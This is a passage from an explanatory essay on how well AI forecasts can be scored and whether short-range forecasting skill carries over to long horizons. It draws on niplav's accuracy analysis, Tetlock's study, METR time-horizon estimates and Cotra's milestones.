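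Two AI models, Fable and Sol, did much of the grading, and they gave different answers about the birthday party. Fable judged it likely that an AI had organised one somewhere without anybody documenting it, while Sol judged this unlikely. Human graders of old predictions also struggle with events that leave no public record. The mathematics paper posed another common problem, because AI could do only part of the task. It had proved publishable results, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't yet explain them well enough to write the paper by itself. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she counted the prediction as beaten "in spirit".

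### From one year to several decades

Nearly all the scored forecasts about AI cover three years or less. They would be more informative about 2050 if people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones, but there is little direct evidence that they do.

In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav analysed more than 90,000 forecasts from Metaculus and an older site, PredictionBook, made between a day and ten years ahead. Overall, accuracy had almost no correlation with how far ahead people were forecasting. On PredictionBook, forecasts were even slightly more accurate on questions that stayed open longer, plausibly because people ask easier questions about distant dates, such as whether some unlikely event will happen in the next decade. When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, those made closer to the date the question was resolved were generally more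 accurate.

niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than guessing. Depending on the method, the answer ranged from less than a day to more than $10^{20}$ years, which is far longer than the age of the universe. Data that stop at ten years can't settle what happens after thirty.

Tetlock's study is more useful here because it followed the same people's forecasts from 5 years to 25. The nuclear specialists were ahead early and stayed ahead, while on borders, where specialists had no early lead, accuracy declined faster. This supports giving some extra weight to people who have done well so far on the same subject. But the study compares only two subjects, and it gives no reason to think that skill at predicting benchmark scores carries over to predicting AI's effects on the world.

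Forecasts that differ little in the short run can also differ greatly later. Suppose one forecaster expects the time horizon to double every four months and another every six. They expect it to grow by factors of 8 and 4 in one year, and by factors of 512 and 64 in three. METR's measurements can be too rough to reveal the twofold gap at one year. For Claude Opus 4.6, it estimated 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

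Past growth can also mislead when the difficulty of a test rises unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who did well by extending the trend from 3 minutes to 30 might have been lucky that difficulty rose so little over that range.

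The predictions that can be scored soon are also a biased sample. Cotra notes that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. When AI reaches them earlier than predicted, forecasters should therefore bring forward their dates for harder, vaguer milestones by less than the size of the error would suggest. Cotra did not automatically raise her probabilities of more extreme developments.

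The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the participants answered them. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The specialists will score 3.2 bits higher than the superforecasters if he does, and 0.12 bits lower if he doesn't.
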